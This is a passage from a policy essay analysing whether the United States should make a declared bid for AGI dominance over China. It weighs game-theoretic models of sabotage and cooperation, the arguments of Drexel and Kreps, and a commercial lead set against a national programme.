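where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns from ordinary AI in each round when both hold back, and F is what it earns when it alone accelerates. With the numbers above and c at 10, the bracket equals 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, restraint has to earn a country at least 1.1 more a year from ordinary AI than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 10 more. So an agreement is easier to keep while AGI seems far away and becomes fragile as it approaches.

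Holding back may not earn a country more from ordinary AI than racing would, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell. The two countries can still cooperate if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. But each must be able to see what the other is doing, and there must be no known last round. Neither country has a reason to hold back in a known last round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

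The model assumes that both countries hold the same beliefs about AGI, whereas Washington and Beijing apparently don't. It also gives no advantage to the country that comes second, though the paper acknowledges that a laggard might benefit from the leader's work. The more China expects to gain by copying, the less reason it has to race or to attack.

Root includes sabotage directly, and his first game is also a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions in which the two might cooperate to limit the spread of AGI appear only when he includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

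His result weakens the hope of a peaceful race, but it doesn't clearly favour restraint. If sabotage is China's best policy whatever the United States does, an American bid adds little to the risk of sabotage, and forgoing the bid won't prevent it. But a bid could easily make preemptive strikes more likely, because it makes each side more afraid that the other will move first.

Repetition helps cooperation in one of these models and harms it in the other. Officials have reason to doubt any claim that game theory has settled the question, because the conclusions depend on payoffs that nobody has measured.

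### The case for racing

The Trump administration mainly fears losing the AI race to China. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes David Sacks, the president's AI czar, as saying it should be "unacceptable to any American" for China to pull ahead in AI and gain the economic and military benefits.

The argument behind this fear is serious, and the commitment problem supports it. If China reached AGI first and became much stronger, it couldn't bind itself to be generous any more than the United States could. Americans might have to accept Chinese terms on Taiwan or trade without a war. American restraint also depends on China holding back, or on American companies staying ahead without help, and an official can't guarantee either.

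Drexel, in *Promethean Rivalry*, adds that a tie would itself be dangerous. He expects little cooperation from Beijing on matters like military AI, genetic engineering and catastrophic accidents, and he thinks that if the United States and China were nearly equal, each would lower its standards to avoid falling behind. He also considers China's weak safety culture a greater source of catastrophic risk than the lack of a treaty. He therefore wants the United States to extend its lead as far as it can and seek "decisive technical superiority". He thinks the competition for dominance is already under way and sees no better option.

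Drexel's argument has some force. Emery, Park and Trager also found in their models that nearly level competitors tend to cut corners. But Drexel mostly recommends more computing power, data and talent, stronger institutions and better diplomacy, and he treats superintelligence as something that may never arrive. His case supports a large general lead in AI, which threatens Beijing much less than a crash programme meant to overpower it.

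The fear of Chinese coercion is the best reason to race. As the second row of the earlier table shows, if a Chinese victory were as bad as an American one would be good, the United States could reasonably accept a 4.3 per cent chance of nuclear war. But the belief that AGI would make such coercion possible also implies a higher risk of attack. If AGI can't overcome a nuclear arsenal, as Fearon argues, American submarines would protect the United States from a Chinese AGI just as China's weapons would protect China from an American one, and losing the race would be unpleasant but survivable. If AGI can overcome a nuclear arsenal, losing would be a catastrophe for either country, and Beijing would have a much stronger motive to stop the American project. An official shouldn't combine the high stakes of the second case with the low attack risk of the first.

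### Whether a large lead would deter China

Another argument for racing is that a big enough lead would protect the leader from attack. The leader would have the best cyber defences and the best chance of finding out who had attacked it. Since briefly delaying the leader does little for a rival that is years behind, Beijing might well decide that sabotage wasn't worth the trouble.

This is plausible once the lead exists, but while the United States was building it, China would see the gap widening and American data centres would still be easy to damage. The lead could frighten Beijing before it was large enough to offer any protection. It would be safest to strengthen the defences before the lead becomes alarming, but a country in a hurry is more likely to build the lead first.

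A lead in weapons also doesn't deter everything. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though only the United States had the bomb. Stalin chose a form of pressure that the bomb was no use against, and China might do the same if it were far behind in AI, perhaps by blockading Taiwan.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race to AGI, if it were also more open, would shorten the dangerous period. She thinks that period is the long approach to AGI, when each government is unsure what its rival can do, what it intends and what it would fight over. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period between 1945 and 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

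She also expects AGI to help keep the peace. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or to sanctions, and what would happen next. Countries that built their own systems could still agree on common methods for testing the forecasts. Leaders who saw similar predictions would be less likely to misread each other.

Uncertainty probably causes some wars, as Kreps argues, but in Fearon's and Powell's models a commitment problem leads to war even when neither side is uncertain. If China is about to lose its security, seeing this more clearly won't reassure it. A faster shift in power also makes the problem worse in Powell's model, because whether war occurs depends on how much power shifts in each period.

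A shorter race is safer only if speeding it up doesn't raise the yearly risk of war too much. Suppose a slow race takes ten years with a 1 per cent chance of war each year, for a total risk of about 9.6 per cent. If a crash programme halves the time but raises the yearly risk to 3 per cent, the total is about 14 per cent. The faster race would be safer only if its yearly risk stayed below about 2 per cent.

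Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. That leaves a long wait for racing to shorten, and time to set up the openness arrangements she wants. If AGI were two or three years away, racing would save little time and leave hardly any for building trust. She further assumes that governments and companies can follow each other's progress through test results, computing capacity and published model information. She admits that a country that reveals its progress may lose out if its rival doesn't do the same, and that China might prefer secrecy.

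Competition seems to work against the care her plan needs. Miles Brundage, who argues against fast racing in the same collection, says AI companies used to hold back some new models for many months, while their reports now typically describe days or weeks of outside testing. He acknowledges that some of this reflects better testing methods. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

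Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and stop treating it as a secret weapon for whoever gets there first. A bid for dominance would do the reverse, so her argument backs fast, open development but offers very little support for the bid.

### A commercial lead and a declared bid

Most of these arguments for speed are really arguments for staying ahead. The United States already has a lead, and companies are paying for it. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or $30 billion to $40 billion in today's money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend roughly 20 times that inflation-adjusted amount in 2026 alone. A government programme would have to be enormous to add much to their spending.

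Washington could also offer companies help such as faster permits, electricity, secure sites and access to secret data. It could force them to pool their chips and researchers, which might speed up one very large project. But pooling would give China a single target, and Washington could provide much of the other help without announcing a bid for world dominance.

A declaration would change how China interprets the same data centres. It would announce the "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" that Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage, so Chinese intelligence would not have to guess. It would also make it harder for officials in Beijing to argue for patience.

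| | Commercial lead | Declared bid |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Profit and better products | Lasting superiority over rivals |
| Likely layout | Several companies at many sites | Possibly one project at a few sites |
| What China can hope for | To copy, buy or catch up | Little, if the bid succeeds |
| Gain in speed over the present | None | Uncertain, perhaps small |
| Added risk of attack | None | Some, and more near the end |

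A commercial lead is less likely to provoke a preventive attack than a declared national bid, but it could still provoke one. If a company came close to superintelligence, the danger to China would be much the same whatever the company's motives, since the US President could take control of the project. Beijing knows this, and an American promise never to take control would be hard to believe. The advantage of a commercial lead is therefore largest now, while AGI is uncertain, and would shrink as the technology got closer.

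Declaring a bid could still make sense if American intelligence had good evidence that China was close to AGI and meant to use it for dominance, and if American companies couldn't stay ahead without a national programme. The chance of winning under restraint might then be well below one in three, and China would already be treating AGI as decisive, so the declaration would reveal less. Neither condition holds on the evidence available in 2026. Chinese policy still favours applications over a crash programme, and American companies are ahead and spending far more than their Chinese competitors.
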